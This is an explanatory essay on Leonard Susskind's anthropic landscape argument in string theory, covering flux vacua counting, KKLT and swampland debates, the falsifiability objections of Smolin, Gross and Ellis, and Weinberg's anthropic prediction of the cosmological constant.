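# Leonard Susskind's anthropic landscape argument and the charge that it abandons prediction

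## Susskind's argument that string theory needs anthropic selection

The anthropic landscape is a proposal about why the constants of nature have the values that physicists measure. Leonard Susskind of Stanford University, one of the founders of string theory, set it out in a 2003 lecture, *The Anthropic Landscape of String Theory*, which Bernard Carr reprinted in 2007 in the collection *Universe or Multiverse?*. String theory describes every particle as a tiny vibrating string and includes gravity along with the other forces. Many string theorists hoped that its equations would have a single realistic solution, which would describe our world. Susskind argued that the equations have a vast number of solutions, each with its own particles and constants, and that some constants have no deeper explanation than the fact that other values would have left nobody to measure them. Lee Smolin, David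 Gross, George Ellis and others replied that such an explanation abandons prediction.

### The puzzle of a small cosmological constant

In this debate, a vacuum is a stable or long-lived state of a theory with lower energy than any nearby state. It need not have the lowest energy of all, just as a ball can rest in a mountain valley when a deeper valley lies beyond the ridge. Fields fill all of space, and once they settle into a vacuum in some region, their values determine the particles, forces and constants there.

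The cosmological constant, written Λ or λ, is the energy of empty space. A positive value speeds up the expansion of the universe, while a negative value eventually makes the universe collapse. Physicists call a space containing only positive vacuum energy de Sitter space, so a positive-energy vacuum is also called a de Sitter vacuum. Anti-de Sitter space has negative vacuum energy instead.

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, Λ, of about 10^-120 in Planck units, which combine the speed of light, Newton's constant and Planck's constant. If gravity and quantum mechanics alone set the vacuum energy, it should be somewhere near 1 in these units.

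Known physics already makes the small value of Λ hard to understand. Quantum theory gives every field some energy even in empty space. Electrons behave as simple points up to energies of at least 100 GeV. In *The Cosmological Constant and the String Landscape*, a talk at the 2005 Solvay conference, Joseph Polchinski calculated that their contribution up to that energy is at least 55 orders of magnitude too large. Experiments show that this kind of energy has weight. Short-lived electrons shift the electrical energy of atomic nuclei by different amounts in aluminum and platinum, and precise comparisons of the two metals show that gravity acts on the shift. Something must therefore cancel the energy in empty space but not inside a nucleus. Before 1998 many physicists expected an unknown principle to make Λ exactly zero, but a tiny nonzero value was harder to explain.

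Anthropic selection explains an observed value by the fact that observers can exist only where the value permits them. In *The Landscape*, a conversation on the website Edge, Susskind (2003) compared our position to that of people on a planet under permanent fog who wonder why the temperature suits them so well. If theirs is the only planet, their mild temperature is a remarkable coincidence. If there are some 10^22 planets, hot and cold, a few will be mild, and the people could not have lived on any of the others. This explanation works only if temperatures actually vary among planets and life is limited to the mild ones. Susskind thought string theory supplies the same kind of variety for the constants of physics.

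### From one theory to a landscape

The lecture opens by recounting how string theorists expected one theory but found five. They later discovered that the five are linked solutions of a single structure, which also includes an eleven-dimensional theory called M-theory. The solutions differ in the values of their moduli, quantities such as the size and shape of the extra dimensions that string theory requires and that are too small for us to see.

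All of these well-understood solutions are supersymmetric, meaning every particle has a partner of equal mass. They also have a Λ of exactly zero and contain massless particles that nobody has observed. Susskind concluded that none of them can be our world. Anyone who wants string theory to describe nature must therefore believe in other, isolated solutions, which Susskind pictured as islands off the coast of the supersymmetric region. He found the remaining hope, that only one or a handful of these islands exist, "completely implausible" and guessed that they number in googols (a googol is 10^100) or more.

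Susskind gave two reasons for the guess. The first was the accelerating expansion of the universe. If string theory had only a few non-supersymmetric vacua, it would be extremely unlikely for one of them to have a Λ as small as ours, so he reasoned that there must be an enormous number, with almost every possible value of Λ. He was assuming that string theory is true and inferring the number of vacua from astronomical observations. The second reason was that string theorists had begun to construct such vacua.

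Susskind called the set of string vacua the landscape, and others adopted the name. The name comes from treating energy as altitude. The supersymmetric solutions form a flat plain at altitude zero. Beyond it lie hills and valleys, and the floor of each valley is a vacuum whose altitude is its Λ. Neighboring valleys typically differ in altitude by a sizeable fraction of a Planck unit, so a valley floor at 10^-120 Planck units has much higher hills around it.

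### Counting vacua with fluxes

The arithmetic came from Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski (2000), in *Quantization of Four-form Fluxes and Dynamical Neutralization of the Cosmological Constant*. A flux is a field, similar to a magnetic field, that threads the extra dimensions. Quantum mechanics allows it only in whole units. Each flux adds an energy proportional to the square of its number of units, so that

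λ = λ₀ + Σ cᵢnᵢ²

Here λ₀ is the vacuum energy without any flux, which Bousso and Polchinski took to be large and negative. The whole number nᵢ counts the units of the i-th flux, and cᵢ is a positive constant that depends on the shape of the extra dimensions.

Suppose that λ₀ is −1 in Planck units and that there is one flux, with c = 0.011. Nine units of it give λ = −0.109 and ten give +0.100, with nothing in between. A second flux, with c = 0.013, allows more combinations, and one of them happens to land closer to zero without any tuning. Seven units of the first flux and six of the second give λ = −1 + 0.539 + 0.468 = +0.007. Every further flux multiplies the combinations and narrows the gaps between the possible values of λ.

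The simplest shape for the seven extra dimensions of M-theory is the 7-torus, the seven-dimensional analogue of a doughnut's surface. Each flux involves three of the seven directions, and there are (7 × 6 × 5)/(1 × 2 × 3) = 35 ways to choose three. If each flux can take ten values, there are 10^35 vacua. If their energies are spread evenly over a range about one Planck unit wide, the expected number in a window of width 10^-120 is 10^35 × 10^-120 = 10^-85, so the window almost certainly contains none. With 150 fluxes there are 10^150 vacua, and about 10^30 of them fall in the window. The shapes that string theorists use to imitate known particle physics can have hundreds of fluxes, so Susskind thought it highly likely that at least one vacuum falls in the window.

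Bousso and Polchinski made a more careful estimate that also accounts for the size of each flux unit. About 100 fluxes suffice if the energy scale of a unit is roughly a sixth of the Planck scale. If some of the extra dimensions are unusually large, four fluxes can be enough.

The even spread is an assumption, but it needs to hold only near zero. In its favor, nothing in the formula makes zero a special value, and constants cᵢ with no simple ratio between them will scatter the sums. But a symmetrical shape gives many combinations the same energy. On the plain torus, reversing the direction of any flux leaves λ unchanged, so there are fewer distinct values than combinations. The fluxes also push on the extra dimensions and so change the constants cᵢ, but Bousso and Polchinski treated the geometry as fixed. Polchinski later put the minimum number of vacua at 10^120, or 10^60 if supersymmetry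 survives down to energies that colliders can reach, and said that strong fluctuations in the distribution would raise both figures. He also said that nobody yet knew whether string theory has enough vacua.

### How possible vacua become real regions

A list of possible vacua explains nothing if only one of them exists. Susskind therefore needed a process that produces many of them, and he used quantum tunnelling and inflation.

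A positive-energy vacuum can decay when a bubble of a different vacuum forms inside it by tunnelling. The bubble's wall spreads at nearly the speed of light. In the flux picture the wall is a membrane, and one of the whole numbers nᵢ changes by one across it. The space outside expands so fast that the bubbles never fill it, so expansion ends in some regions but always continues somewhere, producing new regions. Susskind took this idea, called eternal inflation, from Andrei Linde, and he credits Alan Guth with the term "pocket universe" for each region. Further bubbles form inside the bubbles. Bousso and Polchinski concluded that every combination of fluxes occurs somewhere, as long as its energy is positive and no flux exceeds its starting value.

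Earlier schemes of this type used a single flux, so the steps in energy had to be tiny to reach a small Λ. The universe took so long to descend them that it ended up cold and empty. Bousso and Polchinski's version uses many fluxes, which allow large steps. The last step can then start from a high-energy vacuum, where quantum fluctuations keep the field that drives ordinary inflation away from its resting point. When the final bubble forms, this field rolls down and fills the new region with heat and matter.

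Susskind also argued that positive-energy vacua must decay. An observer in de Sitter space can see only as far as a horizon, and the region inside behaves like a sealed box with a finite temperature and a finite entropy S. Such a box returns by chance to something near any earlier state after a time of order exp(S). If our universe had arisen as one of these chance returns, its background temperature should be higher than three degrees above absolute zero, because a similar universe at ten degrees has more entropy and would arise far more often. The vacuum must therefore decay before the returns begin, and Susskind gave a general argument that string vacua do. This decay also lets the universe move from one vacuum to another across the landscape.

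A large positive cosmological constant (Λ) scatters matter before galaxies can form, and a large negative Λ makes the universe collapse too soon. Steven Weinberg had worked out this limit on Λ in the 1980s. Observers therefore find themselves in the rare regions where Λ is small, whatever its typical value.

### What the lecture shows and what it guesses

Susskind described his claims as "educated guesses". The lecture's firm claims are fairly modest. The well-understood supersymmetric solutions cannot describe our world, a sum over many fluxes can come extremely close to zero without tuning, and a positive-energy vacuum of the kind then under study decays before random fluctuations would return it to an earlier state. The number of vacua and the range of their constants are conjecture.

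Susskind openly admitted that the cosmology behind his argument was also unsettled. The ordinary rules of quantum mechanics apply to what one observer can see, and all but one of the bubble universes lie beyond that observer's horizon. Work on black holes had persuaded him that no standard quantum description covers both sides of a horizon at once. Although he called the anthropic picture "tempting", he wrote that "there can not be any firm basis" for it until physicists find rules for joining the separate views.

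The lecture's conclusion is that the anthropic principle "comes to the fore whether or not we like the idea". Polchinski likewise held that one cannot avoid it. Both statements are true only on certain conditions:

1. String theory, or some extension of it, describes our world.
2. It has long-lived vacua with positive energy and without supersymmetry.
3. These vacua are numerous enough, and spread densely enough near zero, for some to match the observed Λ.
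4. Eternal inflation or another process turns them into real regions, and this claim makes sense in quantum theory.
5. No other law or process picks out one vacuum or a few.
6. Observers cannot arise in most of the rest.

Together these make it unsurprising that somebody observes a small Λ. Predicting the value we should expect also requires a measure, a rule that assigns probabilities to the members of an infinite multiverse.

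### Do positive-energy vacua exist?

String theorists have disagreed most about whether long-lived positive-energy vacua exist. The flux formula does not settle whether they do, because Bousso and Polchinski assumed a suitable starting point in a region where none of the usual approximations work. Susskind relied instead on a construction from *de Sitter Vacua in String Theory* (Kachru, Kallosh and colleagues, 2003), which had appeared a month before his lecture. Physicists call the construction KKLT, after the initials of its four authors.

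KKLT begins with six extra dimensions and uses fluxes to fix their shape. Quantum effects then fix their overall size, producing a supersymmetric vacuum with negative energy, about −2 × 10^-15 Planck units in the paper's worked example. The construction then adds an anti-D3-brane, a membrane-like object that breaks supersymmetry and contributes positive energy. The brane sits at the end of a strongly warped region, or throat, which shrinks its energy exponentially. If the added energy is too small, the total stays negative, and if it is too large, the extra dimensions expand without limit. In between, the vacuum survives with an energy just above zero. Kachru and colleagues estimated its lifetime to be far longer than ten billion years. They also warned that the adjustable quantities come in whole numbers, which limits how finely the result can be tuned.

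Susskind thought these vacua ugly, "Rube Goldberg contraptions", and did not mind. An anthropic theory asks only that a vacuum be habitable.

Banks, Dine and Gorbatov, in *Is There A String Theory Landscape?*, answered within months. They found the negative-energy vacua plausible but put the positive-energy ones "on much less firm ground". Their main objection concerned the effective potential, an approximate energy function for the moduli whose minima string theorists treat as vacua. In ordinary quantum field theory, the minima of one potential are states of one theory. With gravity, Banks and colleagues argued, conditions at the far edge of space and time help define the theory, so the same approximate equations can have solutions that belong to different theories, or to none. They added that many of the proposed vacua would probably decay into collapsing universes, where the approximation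 fails altogether.

Polchinski replied that very different underlying descriptions are known to give the same local physics. An experiment in a large anti-de Sitter space should give the same result as the same experiment in flat space, and he saw no reason why an inflating region should be an exception. He conceded that a skeptic could say the approximations are not fully under control in any example. He expected this to remain true for any vacuum like ours, because such a vacuum has no adjustable parameter that could make the errors arbitrarily small.

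Many proposals followed in later years, but physicists did not agree on any example of a de Sitter vacuum. In 2018 Obied, Ooguri and colleagues suggested in *De Sitter Space and the Swampland* that this failure might reflect a general law. The swampland is the set of theories that look consistent until one adds quantum gravity. They conjectured that in any theory outside the swampland, the slope of the potential V obeys |∇V| ≥ cV, where c is a positive constant. The slope is zero at a minimum of the potential, so V cannot be positive there. If they are right, the landscape that Susskind needs does not exist.

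The evidence for this conjecture was largely examples that obey it and theorems about restricted classes of models. Its original form is very probably false. *Asymptotic Observables and the Swampland* (2021) points out that the potential of the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass, almost surely violates the bound at its maximum, where the slope is zero and the energy is positive. A refined version, which *The Swampland* (2019) reviews, allows such maxima but still forbids minima with positive energy. That review left the existence of positive-energy vacua an open question, and noted that simple examples had not turned up in many places in string theory where they could have.

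The most concrete progress since then gives Susskind limited support. In *Candidate de Sitter Vacua* (2024), McAllister, Moritz and colleagues combined all the ingredients of KKLT in explicit examples for the first time. They built 33,371 configurations with a single anti-D3-brane in a throat, and in five of them the calculation gave a positive-energy valley. But the calculation is only leading-order. It omits corrections to the energy of the anti-brane and some quantum corrections to the potential, and it allows odd numbers of flux units that the full theory may forbid. McAllister and colleagues therefore did not claim to have established that such vacua exist. *String perturbation theory of Klebanov-Strassler throat* (2024) calls the anti-brane corrections the "worst offender" among the unknowns.

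*TASI Lectures on de Sitter Vacua* (McAllister and Schachner, 2025) describes a search of 416 geometries and about 240 million choices of flux that found only 30 candidate vacua. McAllister and Schachner reject the complaint that the approximations cannot be made arbitrarily good, because no vacuum in a finite landscape could pass that test, but they do want to be able to estimate the next correction. They are cautious about anthropic selection. To judge it, they write, physicists would probably have to construct parts of the landscape in full detail, and that work "has just begun".

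Work from 2026 has not settled the question. The review *Dark energy from string theory* (2026) finds that problems of control remain even in the newest KKLT models. *An M-theory dS maximum from Casimir energies on Riemann-flat manifolds*, a January paper cited in *de Sitter in String Theory vs. Gibbons & Hawking* (2026), presents a positive-energy solution, but it sits on a hilltop and Susskind's argument needs valleys. In October, *Realisation of de Sitter space as an excited state in string theory* (2026) pointed to persistent obstructions and explored whether a universe like ours could be an excited state that merely resembles a vacuum. If so, the number of valleys might have little to do with the value of Λ. In any case, thirty unconfirmed candidates are far fewer than the 10^120 vacua that the argument may require.

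Susskind has become more guarded. In 2003 he told Edge that string theory "is going to win" and that physicists who denied its diversity would lose. In an interview for CERN Courier's *Lost in the landscape* (2023), he distinguished the precise, supersymmetric theory, which he was certain does not describe our world, from a looser "string-inspired" theory that nobody yet knows how to formulate. He said the landscape is a guess about the looser theory. He still considered a diverse landscape in a very large universe the best explanation of the patterns in cosmology and particle physics. He also doubted the swampland argument against de Sitter space, because our universe looks so much like de Sitter space. But he accepted that the landscape idea could be wrong, and said that in two decades nobody had found a way to confirm it precisely.

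In his blog post *Susskind: String Theory is Not the Theory of the Real World*, the mathematician Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of string theory, concludes from another interview that Susskind no longer argues from string theory. Woit reads him as arguing that if the correct equations, whatever they are, have a vast number of solutions, then anthropic selection among them is a consistent possibility.

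## The charge by Smolin, Gross and Ellis, and the replies

Susskind's critics had different reasons for saying that he had abandoned prediction, so a reply that answers one may not answer the others. Lee Smolin, a physicist at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, argued that a theory with enough universes fits any observation, so no experiment could refute it. David Gross, a string theorist who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, worried that physicists who accept an anthropic answer might stop looking for a calculation that exists. George Ellis, an applied mathematician at the University of Cape Town, objected that nobody can observe the other universes.

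### Smolin's logical argument

In July 2004 Smolin argued, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, that the principle cannot give falsifiable predictions and so cannot be part of science. He took the term from the philosopher Karl Popper. A theory is falsifiable if it yields a definite prediction for a doable experiment and a contrary result would show that at least one of its premises is false. Smolin wanted this rule because experts who disagree about a theory may never have a reason to agree if no result could count against it. A failed prediction can refute a theory, although a successful one does not prove it.

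He reduced the anthropic principle to two premises:

- **A:** There is a very large set of universes, almost or completely cut off from one another, and the constants of physics differ among them.
- **B:** The constants are randomly distributed over the set, and those of our universe are rare.

If A and B are true, our universe belongs to the set, so any property astronomers discover in it is a property of at least one member. No such discovery can therefore contradict A and B. Smolin thought statistics could not help either. Finding that our universe is very unusual would not count against the theory, because B already implies that it is unusual.

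Smolin accepted that some multiverse theories could be scientific. He proposed replacing B with B′, the premise that a physical mechanism produced the universes and gave almost all of them a property W. It must not already be known whether our universe has W, and a feasible experiment must be able to show that it does not. Such a result would refute the proposed mechanism. In a footnote, Smolin allowed a weaker version, in which W need only be present in almost every universe that contains life.

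Later in the paper he made the conditions more precise by comparing two sets of universes. The first is the set the mechanism produces, and the second is a random sample of the universes the theory allows, such as a random sample of string vacua. A property provides a genuine test of the mechanism if it is common among the inhabited universes in the first set, rare among those in the second, and not yet looked for. Plentiful carbon does not qualify if life needs carbon, because every inhabited universe in both sets would then have it.

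Suppose a property is present in 2% of the inhabited universes in the random set and in 98% of those that the mechanism produces. If astronomers find the property, the evidence favors the mechanism over chance by 49 to 1. If they look properly and do not find it, the evidence favors chance by the same ratio. This calculation treats our universe as a typical inhabited one. Smolin also assumes this at this point in his argument, although he later rejects the typicality assumption that other physicists apply to civilizations.

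He argued that eternal inflation fails his conditions for most constants. It operates at energies of 10^15 GeV or more, where every known particle is light enough to be treated as massless. The masses of electrons and quarks therefore hardly affect which universes it produces, so their values should be distributed as they are in the random set. He offered his own theory, cosmological natural selection, as one that meets the conditions.

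### A test with a coin

Smolin's argument from A and B proves too much, because it implies that nobody could ever test whether a coin is fair. The theory that a coin is fair permits all 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, so no sequence can contradict it. It also makes each sequence rare, with a probability of about one in a million.

Suppose, though, that the coin lands heads 18 times in 20 tosses. A rival theory, on which it lands heads nine times in ten, gives that exact sequence a probability of 0.9^18 × 0.1^2, or about 0.0015. The fair-coin theory gives it about 0.00000095. The sequence is roughly 1,600 times as probable on the rival theory, which is strong evidence against a fair coin even though nothing has been ruled out. Statisticians call the probability that a theory gives to the observed data its likelihood. Comparing likelihoods can test a theory even if it permits every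 possible outcome.

The comparison works only if both theories supply probabilities. The bare statement that a coin can land either way permits the same sequences, but no run of tosses could count against it. The landscape is in the same position until someone adds a measure.

Premise B does not prevent the comparison, because a vacuum that is rare among all universes can still be common among inhabited ones. If one vacuum in a million allows life, and 90% of those have some further property found nowhere else, then less than a millionth of all vacua have the property, but a typical observer has a 90% chance of seeing it. Failing to see it would be evidence against the theory. Smolin's footnote and his later conditions allow for this, but his short argument from A and B does not.

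Smolin also claimed that no theory can make a falsifiable prediction if its universes match the random set. That seems too strong. He is right that such a prediction cannot favor one mechanism over another that produces the same universes. But it can still count against the idea that a constant varies at random, if the rival is a law that fixes the constant everywhere.

### Susskind's reply on Edge

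Smolin had asked Susskind to comment on the paper. Susskind had not read it and asked for a summary, then sent his answer to a list of physicists. Several more messages followed within days. The website Edge published them in August 2004 as *Smolin vs. Susskind*, together with a final letter from each man. Each wrote his final letter without seeing the other's and could not change it afterwards. They agreed that fundamental physics probably allows a landscape and that there may be a multiverse, but disagreed about how universes reproduce and whether anyone could test Susskind's version.

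Susskind returned to his example of a fogbound planet. This time a local philosopher complains that the existence of other planets is unfalsifiable because nobody can see through the clouds. Susskind expected us to laugh at the philosopher, because other planets obviously exist. But this is obvious to us because we can see them. The example shows that an unfalsifiable claim may be true, but not whether the people under the clouds should believe it.

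In his next and better argument, these people measure their planet's average temperature and get 50°C to a hundred decimal places. Life's need for liquid water explains a temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, but not the exact midpoint. If habitable planets' temperatures are spread evenly over that range, the chance of so close a match is about 10^-102. An unknown law that sets the temperature at the midpoint would make the match certain. The inhabitants should then give up the anthropic explanation, and they can conclude this without seeing through the clouds. Susskind said that Steven Weinberg had put anthropic selection to a similar test by predicting that Λ would not be exactly zero.

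The example answers the claim that a random set of universes can never be tested. But the result would refute only the anthropic explanation of the temperature, not the existence of the other planets. The result also depends on how temperatures are spread among habitable planets, a difficulty Smolin had raised in an earlier message. If nothing fixes the spread, theorists can adjust it until the observed value looks probable, and "no one can prove they are wrong to do so".

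Susskind also cited two earlier ideas that critics had called unfalsifiable, quarks and inflation. Opponents of quarks objected that nobody can pull a single quark out of a proton, and critics of inflation objected that the hot, opaque early universe hides the inflationary period from view. By his account, physicists tested quarks indirectly within a few years and confirmed inflation within about twenty. He concluded that people who call an idea unfalsifiable often just lack the imagination to see how to test it.

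These are good examples against the demand that scientists observe everything they talk about. Susskind guessed that Smolin was making that demand, but Smolin's definition requires only a doable experiment with a definite prediction, and the quark theory met that requirement. Physicists used the theory to calculate patterns in the debris of proton collisions, and experiments confirmed them. For the landscape, Susskind could offer only Weinberg's prediction and his own confidence that indirect tests would come.

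Part of the letter relies on authority. Susskind began by admitting that an expert arguing before the public can often do little more than say "Trust me" and add that so-and-so agrees. He pointed out that an early paper on Smolin's theory had only 11 citations, while six papers on his own side of a dispute about black holes had nearly 6,000 between them. He ended by saying that Weinberg, Polchinski, Linde and the astronomer Martin Rees took the anthropic principle seriously and did not need anyone to tell them what good science is. Readers could check the arguments in the six papers, but those arguments concern what happens to information in a black hole and have no bearing on whether anthropic selection is testable. The famous names show only that the idea had serious supporters. Opponents could also point to a majority. Participants at the Strings 2005 conference voted on whether Λ has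 an anthropic explanation, and the idea lost, according to the headline of Hewett (2005), *Democratic Vote Squashes Anthropic Principle*.

### Gross on giving up too soon

Gross believed in string theory as firmly as Susskind did. Texas Public Radio (2006) described Gross as a strong proponent and quoted him on the need for faith in such speculative work. He objected to anthropic explanation because it might end the search for a real calculation.

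Gross made the case in July 2003, five months after Susskind's lecture, when he closed the Strings 2003 conference in Kyoto. In his slides, *Closing Remarks* (Gross 2003), he compared anthropic reasoning with the "bootstrap" of the early 1960s. Physicists then could not identify the constituents of protons and neutrons, and every attempt to describe the strong nuclear force with quantum fields had failed. Supporters of the bootstrap concluded that there were no fundamental constituents, only general principles. Gross later helped create quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and the force between them. It made much that had looked beyond calculation calculable in principle, including the nuclear physics on which stars and life depend.

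Gross thought string theorists were repeating the mistake. They had perhaps 10^1000 vacua, had failed to find a principle that selects one, and were concluding that no such principle exists. He pointed out that they did not yet have a single consistent cosmology. If string theory allowed only one, that might determine the vacuum. On his last slide, he told the audience never to give up. Susskind told Edge later that year that Gross liked to quote this line to young physicists and that it came from Winston Churchill.

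Gross knew the bootstrap at first hand because its champion, Geoffrey Chew, had been his adviser. In a 2013 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Waiting for the Revolution*, he recalled setting out to disprove quantum field theory and ending up showing that it worked. He still rejected the landscape, the multiverse and the anthropic principle, which he said "presume that we are stuck, conceptually". He was willing to accept indirect evidence for things nobody can see, such as quarks, and he thought strings might turn out to be another case.

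The history of QCD is a good reason not to treat a failed search as proof that there is nothing to find, but it is not much evidence that a formula for Λ exists. Physicists no longer expect a fundamental law to give the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Λ could be like that. Even QCD, Gross's best example, leaves unexplained some of the numbers that matter most for life. Gross writes on his slide that the theory fixes all its dimensionless parameters if one neglects the quark masses. Those masses help determine the neutron's mass, and Smolin notes that a neutron one percent heavier would leave no stable nuclei.

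Susskind dismissed this objection, telling Edge that looking for a unique answer was "a fool's errand". In *Exploring the landscape*, a 2018 Stanford News article, he said that critics who hate the idea must offer a better one. But a search can be worth continuing even if it has not yet produced an alternative.

Sean Carroll, a physicist then at the California Institute of Technology, gives a more useful answer in *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018). He argues that if Λ varies from place to place, no formula can fix its value everywhere, so looking for one is much less worthwhile than it would be if there were no multiverse. Since nobody should be certain whether there is a multiverse, he thinks it healthy for physicists to pursue different approaches. On this view, Gross was right to keep looking for a formula but had no grounds for asking everybody else to do the same.

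Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, also disliked the anthropic idea at first but later came to a position similar to Carroll's. He told the CERN Courier that he had "mellowed" and reluctantly took the anthropic alternative seriously. He did not know whether it was correct, but he found it a useful yardstick for other proposals. Woit (2021) quotes the interview with dismay in *Witten Goes Anthropic*.

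### Ellis on universes that nobody can observe

Ellis stated his objection most publicly in *Defend the integrity of physics*, a *Nature* article written with the astrophysicist Joseph Silk (Ellis and Silk 2014). They were responding to colleagues who, as they saw it, wanted to excuse elegant theories from experimental testing. They complained that the multiverse explains a small Λ by appealing to regions that nobody can ever see, and that the same explanation would be available whatever astronomers measured. The explanation also relies on unverified string theory and on speculative ways of producing the universes. They accepted that a measurement of the curvature of space could refute Susskind's version, but said many other versions would survive.

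The philosopher Richard Dawid had argued that a theory becomes more credible when a long search turns up no rival. Ellis and Silk replied that the rival may not have been found yet, and that experiments have refuted beautiful theories before. They mentioned unimodular gravity, a modified form of general relativity that can also explain why Λ is not enormous. They wanted supporters of any theory to say what evidence would make them abandon it, and they suggested that journals could classify untestable work as mathematics.

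The comparison with a coin makes this objection more serious. Somebody who doubts the probabilities assigned to a coin can toss it another thousand times, but cosmologists have only one universe to observe. Any probabilities in a multiverse theory must therefore come from the theory itself, and physicists need some independent reason to trust that theory.

Carroll lists the *Nature* article among the attacks he is answering. He thinks falsifiability is a rough stand-in for two real virtues: a theory should say something definite, and scientists should judge it by how well it accounts for what they observe. He distinguishes five levels of testability:

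1. No conceivable observation could conflict with the theory, which was Popper's opinion of Freud.
2. We can imagine a test but can never carry it out, such as looking beyond the cosmic horizon.
3. The laws of physics allow a test, but it is hopelessly impractical, such as building a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy.
4. We can do a test, but it covers only some versions of the theory.
5. We can do a test that would settle the matter. General relativity would have failed if large masses did not bend light.

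Carroll thinks the important distinction is between the first level and the rest, because a theory at any of the other levels might be true. He puts the multiverse in general at level 2 and some specific models at level 4. If pocket universes form often enough, some should have collided with ours and left circular marks in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Astronomers have searched for these marks and used the results to set limits on such models. Carroll thinks it would be very strange to call the same idea scientific when the collision rate is high and unscientific when it is low.

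He also shows that falsifiability is not enough to make a theory worth believing. Take general relativity, and then add a rule that gravity will become repulsive in the year 2100. The two theories fit all present evidence equally well and are equally falsifiable, but no sensible physicist gives them equal credence. Carroll describes the actual practice with Bayes's theorem:

P(T|D) = P(D|T) × P(T) / P(D)

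Here P(T) is the credence that a theory T deserves before we have the data D, and P(D|T) is the theory's likelihood. P(D) is the average likelihood over all the theories under consideration, weighted by their prior credences. P(T|D) is the credence that T deserves once we have the data. Unobservable universes can enter this calculation because they may change P(D|T), the probability of what we see here.

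This is a good answer to the complaint that other universes can't be observed, but a weaker one to the complaint that a multiverse could explain anything. Carroll says that even if everything happens somewhere, there can still be rules about how often each thing happens, and that statistical mechanics and quantum mechanics need a measure too. But physicists can check those theories by repeating experiments, and Carroll admits that it is hard to imagine an experiment that would reveal the right measure for the multiverse. The best hope he offers is that a future theory of quantum gravity might favor one.

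Carroll concedes that after another century of progress our credence in the multiverse might still lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Smolin wanted to avoid this kind of lasting disagreement, and he called it an ethical imperative for scientists to consider only falsifiable theories. He granted, though, that A and B might be true, in which case some basic questions would never have a scientific answer. He thought physicists should look for testable alternatives before accepting that. Carroll would include the multiverse among the candidates from the start and give it whatever credence the evidence allows.

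## The cosmological constant as a disputed success

Susskind cited Steven Weinberg's work on Λ as his main example of a test that anthropic selection had passed. Smolin denied that this work tested any anthropic claim. They disagreed partly because Weinberg had made two arguments. He first set an upper limit on Λ by arguing that galaxies could not have formed if it were too large. He also predicted that, if anthropic selection is all that keeps Λ small, its value should not lie far below that limit.

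### The limit from galaxies

Galaxies form when slightly denser patches of the early universe collapse under their own gravity, and a positive Λ opposes this collapse. As space expands, matter thins out but Λ, the energy density of empty space, stays constant. Λ eventually dominates, and patches that have not begun to collapse by then never will. Λ therefore cannot be much larger than the density of matter when the earliest galaxies formed. If they formed at a redshift of 5, the universe has since expanded sixfold, and matter was 6³ = 216 times as dense then as it is now.

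On this basis, Weinberg (2000), in *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, put the limit on Λ at about 200 times the present density of matter. The measured Λ is about 2.3 times that density, so the limit is nearly 90 times the observed value, which Smolin rounds to a factor of a hundred. Weinberg thought this limit was a great improvement on an error of 120 orders of magnitude, "but not good enough".

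Smolin objected that this argument does not depend on the existence of life. He compared it with Fred Hoyle's prediction about carbon. Carbon is plentiful, and the Big Bang could not have made it, so stars must have. Hoyle worked out that stars could do so only if the carbon nucleus has an excited state, or resonance, at a particular energy, and experimenters then found it. A creature made of something other than carbon could have reasoned in the same way, although people often call the prediction a success for anthropic reasoning because we are made of carbon. If the experiment had failed, Hoyle would have looked for another source of carbon rather than question the existence of life or the number of universes.

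The same holds for Λ. If astronomers had measured a value far above Weinberg's limit, they would have had to correct their theory of galaxy formation, whether or not other universes exist. In his emails with Smolin, Susskind conceded that Smolin would be right if the limit were all Weinberg had.

Smolin is right that the limit does not test anthropic selection. But selection may still explain why Λ is below the limit, which the existence of galaxies shows but does not explain. Weinberg's prediction is more directly relevant to whether that explanation is true.

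### The predicted value

Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, calculated what astronomers throughout a multiverse should expect to measure. The probability of observing a given value depends on two things:

P_obs(Λ) ∝ P(Λ) × A(Λ)

Here the prior P(Λ) describes how common each value is among all universes, and A(Λ) is the average number of astronomers who measure that value.

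Martel and colleagues used a flat prior, with P the same for every value in the habitable range. That range is a tiny part of the range that particle physics would suggest, and almost any smooth curve is nearly level over so short a stretch. The exception would be a curve with a spike or gap at Λ = 0. They compared Λ = 0 to zero degrees Fahrenheit in the Antarctic ice. Nothing special happens to ice at that temperature, and likewise there is no reason to expect a spike or gap at Λ = 0. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *On likely values of the cosmological constant*, called the assumption of a flat prior Weinberg's conjecture and gave an example in which it fails. Weinberg replied that it holds for a large class of models.

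For A, Martel and colleagues used the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. This considerably raises the chance of a Λ as low as ours, because galaxies become scarce well before the limit and more astronomers therefore live at low values. If every value up to the limit were equally hospitable, the chance would be about one in 90.

In Martel and colleagues' results, 90% of astronomers measure a Λ between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average. Weinberg later put the chance of a value as low as ours at 5% to 12%, the figures Smolin quotes. On Martel and colleagues' curve, these percentages correspond to about 0.02 and 0.06 times the average.

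In *Living in the Multiverse*, Weinberg (2005) repeated the calculation with better data and got a probability of 7.2% or 15.6% for a Λ as small as ours, depending on how much matter must collapse together to retain the heavy elements made by the first stars. In the more favorable case, the median vacuum energy density is 13.3 times the density of matter, or about six times the observed Λ, so our value is low but not surprisingly so.

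### Whether the prediction took a risk

Susskind replied to Smolin that the prediction could easily have failed. He said nearly everyone he knew had been certain that Λ was exactly zero. Vilenkin writes in *Anthropic predictions* that almost all particle physicists believed this.

Observations could have counted against the anthropic explanation of Λ. In 1986 a count of galaxies suggested a Λ of about a tenth of the density needed to make space flat, compared with the modern figure of about seven tenths. According to Weinberg, physicists recognized that a value that small would have no anthropic explanation. Martel and colleagues also said in advance that a Λ more than a hundred times below the average would count as failure. Weinberg recalled that the editor of the *Astrophysical Journal* objected to anthropic papers. To get theirs published, he and his coauthors had to point out that it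 gave a strong reason to abandon the anthropic explanation if Λ proved too small.

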